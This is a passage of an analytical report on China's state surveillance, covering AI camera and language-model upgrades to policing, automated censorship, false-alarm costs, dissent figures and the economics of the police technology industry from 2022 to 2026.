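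The authorities could track almost anyone in a city, yet they did not prevent these protests. In Zhengzhou, officials knew the date of the gathering in advance and could identify the bank's customers. In November they had no list of likely participants. Many of those who joined were protesting for the first time, AFP reported, and tens of millions of people shared their complaint. Turning everyone's code red would have amounted to another of the lockdowns people were protesting against.

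Finding the participants afterwards was much easier. Police used faces, phones and informants, according to Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters*. They called some people in Beijing who had only stopped briefly at a protest and had not been approached by an officer there. In DW's *China fights lockdown protests by targeting smartphones*, a lawyer said the police had probably used the location of their phones. This inference fits Pei's account of how police traced people who had covered their faces. Because police could trace people this way, they did not have to follow thousands of them in advance.

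### Why the government gave up the controls

In early December, the government suddenly abandoned the policy. The protests probably contributed, but the controls were also failing for other reasons. Omicron, the variant then spreading, was much harder to contain, and the state news agency Xinhua acknowledged in January that the social costs of prevention had been rising. Nobody outside the leadership can say how much each factor mattered.

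Vested interests may have helped to prolong the policy, but they could not save it once the central leadership wanted it to end. Testing companies had made large profits, and millions of people had jobs that depended on mass testing, yet one agency in Beijing cut its testing sites from 100 to seven within weeks. This counts against the view that vested interests keep expensive controls in place. Firms that sell surveillance to the police may be harder to cut off, because a government will always have some unrest to fear, even after it declares a pandemic over.

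The government gave up the expensive controls on the whole population but kept the means to pursue particular people, which is closer to Xu's theory that stable dictatorships avoid repressing everyone. The health code restricted loyal party members as well as dissidents, damaged the economy and gave people across the country the same complaint. Phone tracking after the protests affected far fewer people and did not require businesses to close.

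The state also kept many of the people and powers it had brought into neighbourhoods during the pandemic. Taisu Zhang expected the leadership to keep them, even though local governments were short of money, because relations with the public had become so strained. He described a vicious cycle in which tension leads the state to monitor people more closely, and closer monitoring reveals more tension.

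In March 2023, Wuxi publicly deleted a billion pieces of pandemic data, but few other places followed. Guangdong's police had already launched a "residence code" in September 2022. It links an identity number to an address, and residents can use it to enter libraries, museums and hospitals. Thornton warns that the code gives officials an easy way to shut listed people out of public places. Unlike a lockdown, such a ban would barely affect anyone else.

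## The upgrade of cameras and police work with newer AI, 2024 to 2026

In November 2022, Chinese police could trace almost anyone whose name or phone they had, but their cameras did little to help them notice trouble among strangers. In 2024, after a series of violent attacks, Public Security Minister Wang Xiaohong issued a directive, and local police have since been upgrading the camera network. They are adding vision software that recognises actions and objects as well as faces, and language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Chinese officials call building AI into security work "intelligentization".

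The newer systems can do some of the desk work that facial recognition left to officers. They can also raise alarms about many more things, and each alarm an officer has to check uses up some of the labour the systems save.

### Searching and watching video

The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises a May 2026 Financial Times article, for which the newspaper reviewed more than a dozen procurement documents. The older cameras sent their footage to central data centres, where software looked for particular faces and number plates. With the latest cameras from Hikvision, a large Chinese manufacturer, an officer can type a description, such as a woman wearing a red hat, and get matching clips.

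Software of this kind usually turns each piece of video and the typed words into lists of numbers. It is trained to give similar lists to a picture and an accurate description of it, so it can search by finding the video whose lists are closest to the list for the typed words. A user can therefore search for a red hat, for example, without anyone having set up a category for red hats in advance.

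Suppose the police want to find a woman in a red hat who handed out leaflets at some point in a six-hour period, in a district with 200 cameras. Watching all 1,200 hours of footage at four times normal speed would take 300 hours, or about 38 eight-hour shifts. If a text search returns 60 one-minute clips, one officer can check them in an hour. A Hikvision manager told the Financial Times that police no longer need to review footage manually. He has products to sell, but it is plausible that the search saves officers a lot of time on this task.

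Most police forces, though, would have dropped the leaflet case rather than spend 38 shifts on it. When searching takes little staff time, minor cases become worth pursuing, and someone has to visit the woman once the police have found her.

The newer cameras can also send alerts about behaviour. According to the procurement review, they are designed to detect erratic driving, a crowd forming, someone entering a restricted area, or a person who seems about to jump off a bridge. A crowd alert can work without identifying anyone, for example by counting the people in view and triggering when the number passes a limit.

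Alerts about crowds or erratic driving partly answer Pei's criticism that the system misses people who are not on a watch list. With a crowd alert, police in 2022 could have learned within minutes that unknown protesters were gathering. But they would not have had days of warning, and officers would still have had to go there. In an attack like the one in Zhuhai, an alert about erratic driving might come only seconds before the car hits someone.

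Video processing is also moving closer to the cameras. Some cameras now have vision and language models built in. Some agencies keep their old cameras and replace the servers between them and the data centre with AI computers that process the video locally, which reduces cloud costs. A county with little money can therefore get some of the new functions without replacing its whole network.

The known orders are small so far. A tender from Yaodu, in Sichuan province, was for about 175 cameras with video analysis. A police tender in the city of Datong listed cameras that identify people's gender, posture and clothing. The first installations are mostly in dense urban areas and around military and government buildings. By outside estimates, China has hundreds of millions of cameras, so a dozen or so documents give little indication of how much of the network has changed.

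### Police and court records

Chinese police have long collected more information than they could use. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) describes a 2018 police technology handbook that repeatedly mentions concerns about how long it would take to search data on 1.3 billion people. Many officers also lacked the training to enter data properly. A language model can help with both problems, because it can summarise long reports and make sense of badly filled-in forms.

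In 2025 many local police bureaus announced that they had installed models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025). The bureaus mentioned uses such as dispatching officers, analysing data and assessing risks. Police in Weiyuan county, Gansu province, said their platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles' features. These announcements show that even a county bureau can get the software, but not how much work it does.

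Intelligence work may also involve such models. In September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected Chinese government-aligned operation that misused its Claude models, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

The clearest figure for saved labour comes from prosecutors in Anhui province, which introduced an AI system in April 2025 that reportedly cuts the time they need to review a case by 50 to 70 per cent. The system covers theft, intentional injury, traffic accidents and dangerous driving, which are common offences with similar files. In a land dispute like Mrs Lin's, however, the county's main expenses were train tickets, guards and a guesthouse rather than reading the file.

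Shanghai's system also checks the prosecutors. If the model recommends prosecution and the prosecutor wants to drop the case, or it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and fill in an approval form for a superior. This could make it harder to do favours for friends or take bribes, which would reduce the agent problem. But both examples concern leniency, so a prosecutor who thinks a protester should go free now has to do paperwork that following the model would avoid. In Xinjiang, too, officials had more to fear from clearing people than from detaining them.

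### Automated censorship

Software has gone furthest in replacing human labour in online censorship. A social media platform can find, judge and delete a post within seconds without sending anyone out, but when a street camera finds someone, a person still has to go and stop them.

Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, so the companies bear much of the cost of censorship. Ryan and colleagues describe the censorship tools that Baidu, a search and AI company, sells to other firms. Its models screen text, images, audio and video as users upload them and estimate the probability that each item breaks the rules. The system blocks the clearest violations and slows the spread of doubtful items. Human reviewers decide the borderline cases, and their decisions help train the next version of the models.

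Companies still need these reviewers for satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the party considers sensitive. Ryan and colleagues found that the most common salary in 100 job advertisements from 2025 was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month. Some employers asked for "political acumen". More than 3,000 recruitment firms were supplying people for this work. Ryan and colleagues expect better models to reduce the need for reviewers, and their evidence already predates the latest models.

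Commercial models are weaker in Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian because too few customers use these languages to justify the expense of developing models for them. Some companies therefore advertise for reviewers who read Uyghur or Tibetan. A state-funded laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing is developing models for minority languages, and one of its stated goals is a platform to monitor public opinion and warn of trouble.

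Even if these models succeed, they may not reduce the total amount of work. A new law on ethnic unity, which took effect in the summer of 2026, forbids parents from teaching children ideas "not conducive to" unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI can realistically supply the labour to enforce a law this broad, but does not show that AI is doing so. If the argument is right, AI would make new kinds of control possible rather than do the old work with fewer people.

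AI also creates some new cases for the police. In the first half of 2026, they investigated more than 170 cases in which people had used AI tools to create online rumours, and dealt with over 190 people, according to Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026). This is a very small burden for a force of about two million officers.

Censorship could also weaken the grievance loop, because fewer people will copy successful protests if software deletes posts about them. But officials may then take longer to learn about the remaining disputes.

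### Patrol cars, drones and robots

Police have also begun to use robots on the street. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, describes a police robot squad in the city of Wuxi. Its traffic robots tell riders to wear helmets, and other robots answer questions about household registration. The Wuxi police have developed more than 20 specialised robot dogs for jobs such as bomb disposal, disinfection and crowd guidance. They also plan to have robots patrol housing estates on their own and report incidents to a command centre, where officers could watch the robots' video through augmented reality glasses.

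Some cities reportedly have patrol cars with no officer on board. The cars scan the street for false number plates and the faces of people on watch lists, then alert a command centre, according to IBTimes UK's *China's AI Police Cars Use Facial Recognition in a 24/7 Surveillance Shift*. The article does not name the cities or give the number of cars, and it relies partly on social media posts, so it is weak evidence of how common these cars are.

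The evidence for drones is better. A police unit in Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, reported in 2024 that it had more than 560 drones covering 4,200 square kilometres, or about one for every 7.5 square kilometres. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) reports that the group Tibet Watch found in police tenders and purchasing records that the authorities had deployed drone fleets across Tibet for stability maintenance, especially in places prone to protest. In mountains with few roads, a drone could replace a patrol that takes all day.

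These machines mostly extend what officers can see and hear. None of these accounts describes one making an arrest or taking a petitioner home.

### Patents and sales claims

Chinese officials have promised more than this for years. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck 2017) reports that the security chief Meng Jianzhu briefed the party's top leaders in 2017 on using AI to predict threats to social order. The lockdown protests in 2022 still took the police by surprise.

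The latest patents describe similar goals. In February 2026, China Media Project examined several, including one from the Fujian Police Academy for a system that would combine cameras, sound sensors and official reports to detect a "potential mass incident" as it developed. If the system missed an incident, it would review the recordings to improve. Guizhou Normal University proposed using OpenAI's GPT models to predict incidents from reports of people's personality traits, long-term emotional states and exposure to "negative cultural influences". The patent does not specify how to collect information on those influences.

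A law university in Chongqing designed a system to monitor petitioners. Cameras and sound sensors in the places where citizens meet officials would alert the police when someone became agitated. The system would also classify people as high risk if they had gone without steady work for more than a year, had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, or had stayed indoors for a week.

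Mrs Lin could easily meet these conditions. She has no steady work because the county took her field, and she might well raise her voice at the official who refuses to discuss it. The program would count these effects of the dispute as signs that she is dangerous. The police would learn from its warning that she was upset, but not whether the county owed her 15,000 yuan.

Filing a patent does not commit anyone to building the system, and China Media Project calls it an open question whether all of the patented systems will come into full use. Sales claims are even less reliable. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that firms at a police equipment show in Beijing in June 2026 presented cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and "core motivation". Ryan and colleagues warn that both sellers and officials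 have reason to exaggerate, officials because they want to look advanced and in line with national policy.

Tenders and official announcements are better sources. They provide evidence of text search, behaviour alerts, drones and case-handling software, though mostly without independent performance figures. They give much less support to the claim that a program can predict who will protest next month.

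### How false alarms use up the savings

Even a working system saves labour only if it does not raise too many false alarms. Suppose a city's cameras scan faces or scenes ten million times a day, and an officer on an eight-hour shift needs half an hour to deal with each false alarm. These numbers are illustrative, as no Chinese city is known to have published its own.

| False alerts | Alerts a day | Hours of work | Officers' shifts |
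|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scan in 100,000 | 100 | 50 | about 6 |
| 1 scan in 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | about 63 |
| 1 scan in 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 625 |

Even the worst of these systems handles 99.9 per cent of harmless scans correctly, yet it needs a hundred times as much labour as the best. In 2016 Urumqi employed 1,000 people to monitor its cameras. In a city with that many camera staff, the best system in the table would free nearly all of them. The worst would free only about 375, because it would still need the other 625. A city where nobody had been watching the footage would have to find about 625 officers to use the worst system.

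The time needed for each alert matters as much as the number of alerts. Half an hour is realistic if an officer has to go and look. If a short clip shows that a reported crowd is a queue outside a bakery, an officer can dismiss the alert in 30 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 alerts would take 83 hours, or about ten shifts. The platform in Xinjiang created so much work partly because officers could not see on a screen why a household had used more electricity.

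Another AI system could also check the alerts. If it discarded 99 of every 100 false ones, the 10,000 would fall to 100, which is again about six shifts. Language models could make the most difference here, because they can use information the camera lacks. For example, a model could find the permit for a street market and classify the crowd as harmless. But a model with only the same blurred picture as the first system would probably often make the same mistake.

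The second system would also discard some real alerts. An official whose career can end with one protest will want it to pass on anything doubtful, even if that means many wasted trips. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this choice the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". A sensitive system burdens the police and angers innocent people, while a less sensitive one misses real opponents. They think the Chinese government swings between the two errors, tightening control around politically sensitive moments and then suddenly loosening it after a backlash, as it did with the pandemic rules.

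They also argue that neither better AI nor more processing power can solve the problem, because dissidents are so rare. In their example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It finds nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 harmless people.

That goes too far, because the result depends on the 1 per cent error rate. If the system wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 100,000, it would produce about ten false alarms along with the ten real threats, and the police could look into all twenty. Whether such accuracy is possible depends on what the system is looking for. A crowd in a square is visible, so a better model can recognise it more reliably. Whether a lonely man will attack someone next year may depend on facts nobody has recorded and decisions he has not yet made, which more computing power cannot supply.

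The argument is strong against attempts to predict who will become dangerous, such as the searches that followed the Zhuhai attack, but much weaker against systems that detect what people are doing now. Anastasopoulos and Lian partly accept this distinction, agreeing that AI is good at identifying people the police already know. They add that people adapt by wearing masks, leaving their phones at home or changing their slang, which forces the authorities to keep updating their models.

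### Human checks in Hong Kong

On 16 November 2026, Hong Kong's police switched on facial recognition across SmartView, a network of more than 10,000 cameras on lampposts, government buildings and police vehicles. The police say that officers will review anything the system flags and investigate by other means before acting (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*). Only a small number of trained officers may use facial recognition, and a supervisor must approve each use.

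These rules should prevent some errors and abuses. They also limit how much labour the software can save. The police say it will free officers for other work, which could well be true for an investigator who would otherwise have watched hours of footage. But the city plans to have 60,000 cameras by 2028. If flags increased in proportion, reviewing them would take six times as many hours, unless the software became more accurate or officers spent less time on each flag. The police might then be tempted to relax the rules.

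Shanghai's Pudong district has aimed for less human involvement. Its "City Brain" platform combines data from at least 290,000 cameras and many other sources. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, ordered software from Baidu that would automatically alert the district to crowds. The town also wanted the system to enforce rules against illegal parking and street vending by itself. Ryan and colleagues could not establish exactly how this works in practice, but software that identified a car's owner and issued a fine could carry out the whole penalty without an officer at the scene, as software can in censorship.

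### A workaround for a divided bureaucracy

Intelligentization is partly meant to save labour, but *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study by Rinaldi and Mei (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, argues that it is also a response to how China's security agencies are organised. Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security, but the bureaucracy that carries out the work remains fragmented. Rinaldi and Mei call the use of AI "a workaround, not a restructuring".

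A restructuring might merge agencies, force them to share files, or change how superiors grade local officials. Each step would take power from someone. An AI platform can instead leave the existing agencies in place and give central leaders a better view of what those agencies are doing.

Leaders might prefer this because combining police data has been slow. The police began a national "smart policing" programme in 2017, partly to make provincial bureaus combine their databases, and NetAskari reports that this work was still going on in late 2025. Local departments were also reluctant to share health code data during the pandemic.

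Language models could make the workaround more effective than older software did. Combining databases used to require every bureau to record the same facts in the same format. A model can extract the same facts from one county's table and another county's rambling report. But it cannot read a report that a county never sent, and the people it is supposed to monitor decide what to send.

Rinaldi and Mei warn that the push to remove old vulnerabilities with AI may create new ones. Bad information is a likely one. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials may suppress alerts or exaggerate threats, depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. Leaders have always received distorted reports, but a map with risk scores for every district can look more objective than a memo from a county secretary. Beijing may know less than before if it trusts the map and sends fewer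 inspectors.

A shared platform also concentrates technical risk. A fault or break-in that would affect only one county if each had its own system could affect every county that depends on the same model. For example, a model that learned from old police files to ignore property owners might miss their protests across a whole province.

The workaround also does not fix county secretaries' incentives. A platform that counts the petitioners who reach the capital, but not the disputes settled fairly, gives secretaries another reason to stop petitioners and no new reason to settle their disputes.

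### Crime and protest figures

Beijing Review reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025 and calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety. It does not compare places with and without the new systems, so other causes could explain the fall. The public also judges the police by the cases they record, so the police have a reason to undercount. Most crime has little to do with stability maintenance, and burglaries can fall in a city while the number of unpaid workers rises.

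Recorded dissent in China rose during the upgrade. The China Dissent Monitor, run by the American pro-democracy organisation Freedom House, counts protests and other acts of dissent using news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media. Freedom House's *Protests, censorship increase as labor disputes over unpaid wages reach new peak* reports 5,343 events in 2025, 44 per cent more than the 3,704 in 2024. The rise does not prove that the new tools failed, because the upgrade was still at an early stage, but they were clearly not yet keeping people from protesting.

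The recorded numbers then fell sharply. The figures below come from Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2025) and its later issues. Those for the latest quarter come from a summary by 吳 (2026) in *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計*.

| Quarter | Recorded events | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 1,392 | +45% |
| October to December 2025 | 1,363 | +8% |
| April to June 2026 | 846 | −45% |
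| July to September 2026 | 948 | −33% |

Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) gives censorship as the main suspected cause of the fall, so it cannot readily be credited to AI policing. On 12 February 2026, China's internet regulator told social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that the number of protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, was 50 per cent lower from March to June than in the year before the campaign.

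Fewer posts could also mean fewer protests. The timing supports Freedom House's explanation that censorship reduced the posts, as does a similar lasting drop after a censorship campaign in early 2024, but its estimate is preliminary. How much censorship lowers the protest count depends on how many protests the researchers can find only through such posts. If half the posts had disappeared and the researchers could find protests in no other way, the 846 events would correspond to about 1,700 under the old conditions, more than the roughly 1,540 of a year earlier. If they could have found half the protests in other ways, the corrected figure would be about 1,130, which would still be a decline from the year before.

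Platforms probably used AI for much of the campaign, since AI now does most of their screening. If so, AI has made protest counts a worse measure of whether AI is reducing protest. Beraja and colleagues could argue that censors mostly left reports of local unrest alone before 2020, but that assumption would be much harder to rely on for 2026.

The protests that researchers still find are about familiar problems, and censorship is less likely to explain this. From July to September 2026, workers led 44 per cent of them, homeowners 27 per cent and rural residents 9 per cent. More than half of the workers' protests were in construction. Freedom House has recorded over 1,100 protests against land seizures and forced relocation since June 2022, and the yearly number rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2025. It links these protests to local governments' dependence on income from land. Scholars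 were already blaming that dependence for unrest around 2010.

On 21 October 2026, nine construction workers in Shantou, Guangdong, climbed to the top of an apartment building to demand unpaid wages. Cameras that can detect someone about to jump off a bridge could probably be trained to detect workers on a roof. The police would then arrive sooner, but that would not get the workers paid.

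## The police technology industry: who pays and who profits

Local governments buy most of China's police cameras and software, and many are behind on their bills. In 2025 they used part of a 4.4 trillion yuan bond programme to settle overdue payments to companies, according to the Chinese Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026). Police technology firms therefore depend on customers who can't easily afford all the equipment they want.

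Security has taken a shrinking share of China's public spending since 2017, and the largest camera maker earned less from Chinese public bodies in 2024 than in 2021. Both facts weigh against the idea of a techno-security complex, which implies that police agencies, officials and firms can keep security spending growing whether or not anyone needs the tools. Even so, officials and firms have reasons to buy and sell more equipment than is useful.

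### Security spending since 2012

China spent 711 billion yuan on public security in 2012, the year Xi Jinping became party leader, and 1.44 trillion in 2022. It planned to spend 1.545 trillion in 2025, according to a budget chart by Zhu (2025) in the newspaper China Youth Daily. Growth slowed from about 7.3 per cent a year between 2012 and 2022 to 2.4 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025.

| Year | Public security spending (trillion yuan) | Share of all general public spending |
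|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.71 | 5.6% |
| 2017 | 1.24 | 6.1% |
| 2019 | 1.39 | 5.8% |
| 2022 | 1.44 | 5.5% |
| 2025 (planned) | 1.55 | 5.2% |

The 2018 reorganisation that moved firefighting out of the security budget explains part of the falling share. The new Ministry of Emergency Management, which took over the firefighters and some other units, cost 68.5 billion yuan in 2022. Adding all of that spending back would raise the 2022 share to 5.8 per cent, still below the 2017 level.

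The category also leaves out the Ministry of State Security, the party's political-legal committees and the petition offices. In the national accounts for 2022, China's Ministry of Finance (2023) listed 10.9 billion yuan for petition work under general government offices, 8.6 per cent more than the year before. Stability maintenance therefore costs more than the table shows, and its cost may have grown at a different rate.

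Local governments paid 86 per cent of the public security total in 2022, up from 83 per cent in 2012. Pei puts the local share at 85 per cent. The central government's share was 243.8 billion yuan in 2025, and most of that went to the People's Armed Police. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* puts the force's central budget at 178.8 billion yuan.

These shares show who spends the money, not who supplies it. In 2025, transfers from Beijing covered about 42 per cent of local government spending (10.2 trillion of 24.4 trillion yuan). The ministry does not say how much of the transferred money went to the police. But a poor county may be buying its cameras largely with Beijing's money, which would give it less reason to economise.

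Spending totals cannot show whether AI has saved money, because without it local governments might have hired more people to do the same surveillance, and spending might have risen faster. Technology is also too small a part of the budget to affect the total much. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance*, part of a study of some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020, counted 14.3 billion yuan of purchases that mentioned Sharp Eyes, a national camera programme launched in 2015. It also counted 8.6 billion yuan for facial recognition, some of it under the same programme. Together these sums are less than 2 per cent of what China spent on public security in 2017 alone.

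The notices are certainly incomplete. Even if they cover only a tenth of actual purchases, and all of those purchases took place within four years, local governments would have spent about 57 billion yuan a year on this technology, or less than 5 per cent of the 2017 security budget. If the technology's price fell by a quarter, the budget would shrink by little more than 1 per cent, and a single year's pay rises could offset that saving.

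### Whether the technology raises costs

Pei told Cheung that high technology does not save money, though people think it does. Cameras stop working properly when they are dirty, and China is dusty, so someone has to keep cleaning them. They also need repairs and regular upgrades. Pei expects a weak economy to reduce spending on technology sooner and more sharply than spending on people.

Shawan, a county of about 200,000 people in northern Xinjiang, shows how large the initial cost can be. In 2017 a study for the county recommended 4,791 high-definition cameras and several platforms to connect them. The estimated cost was 105.1 million yuan, or about 22,000 yuan per camera if the sum covers the whole system. Spread over ten years, that is 10.5 million yuan a year before maintenance and repairs.

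At the usual rate of one for every 1,000 residents, Shawan would need 200 grid workers. They would cost 7.2 million yuan a year at the rate paid by the Quanzhou district, which was 36,000 yuan per worker. So even if the cameras had replaced every grid worker in Shawan, the county would have lost money. To pay for themselves, the cameras would also have to replace police officers, who cost more, or prevent expensive trouble.

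Adding AI costs less once the cameras are in place. ChinaFile notes that any camera can work with facial recognition software if its pictures are sharp enough. If Shawan could add new AI functions to its network for 2,000 yuan per camera, the upgrade would cost 9.6 million yuan. Spread over ten years, that is just under a million yuan a year, or the cost of employing 27 grid workers. The upgrade would pay for itself if it did the work of about one in seven grid workers.

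Pei's argument is strongest for the years when China was building its camera network and weaker for the present upgrade, which can use much of that network. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, while wages generally rise. But the savings would disappear if local governments replaced the whole network every few years to comply with a new national programme.

Some local governments have tried to keep costs down. Shawan's study suggested putting street lights on the camera poles, along with LED screens that could show advertisements. Chongxin, a county in Gansu province, asked for nearly 400 cameras in 2019 but listed only five as suitable for facial recognition, three at the bus station and two at a temple that attracts tourists.

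### Why officials buy

Much of the buying follows orders from the central government. Beijing launched Safe Cities in 2003, Skynet in 2005, Smart Cities in 2012 and Sharp Eyes in 2015, and each program led local governments to install or upgrade equipment. Sharp Eyes was supposed to bring video surveillance to all "key public spaces" by the end of 2020. Shawan had 484 cameras when its study was written, too few to meet the central government's requirements, according to the study.

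This kind of target suits officials who want promotion. A county secretary can show visitors a new control room, but has no good way to prove that it prevented a protest. If a protest does break out, a secretary who bought cameras under the national programme is also less likely to be blamed than one who saved the money.

By 2019 at least 998 counties, a third of the total, were buying surveillance equipment. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* reports that the number of purchase notices grew by nearly 1,900 per cent between 2010 and 2019. Some of this growth may have come from agencies posting more of their purchases online.

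The timing of purchases suggests that buyers were responding to instructions and events. Purchases peaked in 2018 and 2019, shortly before the Sharp Eyes deadline, although the data stop in May 2020. Beraja and colleagues found that purchases rose in the quarter after unrest and then fell back. If officials and firms could generate demand by themselves, purchases should have stayed high after the unrest ended.

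The burden of these purchases depended mostly on the buyer's wealth. ChinaFile found that party and government offices in Zhoukou, a city of 11 million people in Henan, spent 270 million yuan on surveillance in 2018, almost as much as the city's education budget. That is only about 25 yuan per resident, so the education figure probably leaves out most schools, which counties usually fund. Beijing's Fengtai district, with 2 million people, spent 127 million yuan, or 64 yuan per resident. That was about 2 per cent of what its education commission spent.

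Departments may also buy equipment to avoid losing unspent money. Chinese finance officials do take back unspent funds, as they did in 2025 with some of the money for stockpiling grain. Showing whether police bureaus rush to buy cameras at the end of the year would require monthly spending records.

In 2025 the central leadership told agencies to keep spending tight, and general public spending came in 3.2 per cent under budget. The central government's own public security spending, however, was 0.4 per cent over budget. Most of this money pays for the People's Armed Police, so the overrun is weak evidence of higher spending on cameras.

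### How firms sell to the police

The Star's *AI-enabled ‘covert’ detention monitoring cameras, drone disrupters headline China police gear fair* (2024) describes annual trade fairs as manufacturers' main opportunity to show new products to police and military buyers. A semi-official association of defence companies organised the 2024 fair. A supplier there said that most visitors were police, equipment retailers or students of law enforcement.

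The products change with the authorities' concerns. *At Beijing security fair, an arms race for surveillance tech* (Li and Cadell, 2018) described a scanner that its makers said could crack a smartphone password in seconds and extract data from messaging apps. By 2024, after the authorities had recently made civilian drones a security priority and restricted them by law, equipment to detect and bring down drones had become a major theme.

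Zhang reports that, with frontline officers in short supply, firms at the June 2026 fair in Beijing said their products could reduce the number of officers a police force needs. The industry thus presents AI as a solution to the manpower limit. Police chiefs can check this sales claim by seeing whether a task takes fewer people. It is much harder to check the claim that a camera measures a suspect's "core motivation". If the camera produces more suspects, the seller can say it has found people the police had missed.

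In February 2024, someone leaked internal files online from i-Soon, a Shanghai-based company that hacked computer systems for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. The leak exposed how i-Soon won police contracts, which companies usually have good reason to hide. i-Soon competed for money from many of the same buyers as AI companies, though AI was not its main business.

Kang and Soo (2024) reported on the files for the Associated Press in *Behind the doors of a Chinese hacking company, a sordid culture fueled by influence, alcohol and sex*. They describe how the company courted officials with banquets and heavy drinking. It conspired with competitors to rig bids and paid "introduction fees" to people who brought it projects. Employees complained about low pay.

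In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. Prosecutors said the company's fee was about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. They said it carried out some intrusions at the authorities' request. In other cases it stole data on its own initiative, then sold or tried to sell it to at least 43 police and state security bureaus.

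If the charges are accurate, the company created some of the demand for its services. A bureau could buy the contents of an exile's email even if it had never thought of reading them. This is good evidence that firms can expand surveillance without orders from higher authorities. It also shows how little power the company had, since it did the work before it had a buyer and had to pay people for introductions.

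The way the police buy foreign equipment also leaves room for bribery. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* explains that contracts for foreign equipment usually go to third parties, which buy it from the manufacturers and supply it to the government. An official who wants a bribe can choose a friendly intermediary without contacting the manufacturer. The intermediary can recover the bribe by charging more or supplying worse equipment.

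Inspectors would struggle to check all these purchases. ChinaFile found more than 8,500 state and party agencies among the buyers in about 22,000 awarded contracts, an average of fewer than three contracts each. The Star cites an article in which the party's own anti-corruption commission called many local anti-corruption agencies "understaffed" and "unprofessional". The i-Soon files do not show how common bribery is among camera suppliers, but a local government that buys cameras because of a bribe has little reason to choose ones that save labour.

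### How dependent the police are on one supplier

Switching to another system can be expensive for a police bureau because its officers know the old software, and years of records may be in a format that a competitor's product cannot read. The bureau also has to exchange data with neighbouring bureaus. Recorded Future's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* concludes that some Chinese police bodies probably looked for American products because their partner organisations already used them.

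This gives a supplier some power to raise prices for maintenance and upgrades, but only locally, because different bureaus have chosen different suppliers. ChinaFile lists nine Chinese manufacturers in the notices, including Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime and Megvii. Many notices also require equipment to follow common technical standards for video networks and alarms, which makes it easier to connect a competitor's camera.

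Language models could either weaken or strengthen suppliers' hold over the police. A model that reads records in any format would make it easier to switch suppliers. But a province that runs all its police work on one company's model could find it hard to refuse a fee increase. Downloadable models such as DeepSeek's reduce this risk, since a bureau can run one on its own computers and hire someone else to maintain it.

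### Insiders who sell police data

Surveillance also produces personal data that officials can sell. Greenberg (2024), in Wired's *China's Surveillance State Is Selling Citizen Data as a Side Hustle*, describes research by the American security company SpyCloud into brokers on Telegram. The brokers recruit people with access to the databases of Chinese agencies and companies, then sell personal records to anyone who pays.

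Police databases create a new form of the agent problem. In 2011, a guard holding petitioners in a guesthouse could take a bribe from one of them or their family. An officer with access to a national database can sell information about people in any province without leaving the office, and that access becomes more valuable as the platform combines more records.

The trade can also add to grievances. A developer in Mrs Lin's county could pay a broker to find out which neighbours she has been calling, then press those neighbours to accept a low price for their land. County officials would not have ordered this or known about it, but residents would have another reason to distrust the police.

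Access records should help catch such sellers, as the records of changed health codes helped investigators in Zhengzhou. A program could flag an officer who opens files unrelated to his cases. But an officer who handles hundreds of cases can hide a few paid searches among them, and brokers can also recruit in telephone companies and banks. Preventing the trade therefore takes more supervision, which adds to the cost of having the data.

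### What strained budgets have done to the industry

Hikvision provides the best evidence of whether the industry can keep its government sales growing, because its annual reports give separate figures for the division that sells to public bodies in China, including police, traffic and city management departments.

| Year | Sales to Chinese public bodies (billion yuan) | Total revenue (billion yuan) | Public bodies' share |
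|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19.2 | 81.4 | 24% |
| 2022 | 16.1 | 83.2 | 19% |
| 2023 | 15.4 | 89.3 | 17% |
| 2024 | 13.5 | 92.5 | 15% |

Sales to public bodies fell by 30 per cent in three years, while the company as a whole kept growing. At SenseTime, which specialises in AI software, revenue from the "smart city" business fell even more steeply, from about 2.1 billion yuan in 2021 to 1.1 billion in 2022. These declines suggest that the firms could not make local governments buy whatever they were selling.

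The figures have other possible explanations. Hikvision may have lost orders to competitors, or governments may have bought the same number of cameras at lower prices. Cheaper cameras would hurt the company but ease the cost limit. 2021 may also have been an unusually good year, since many cities had just finished their Sharp Eyes projects and had the money to continue.

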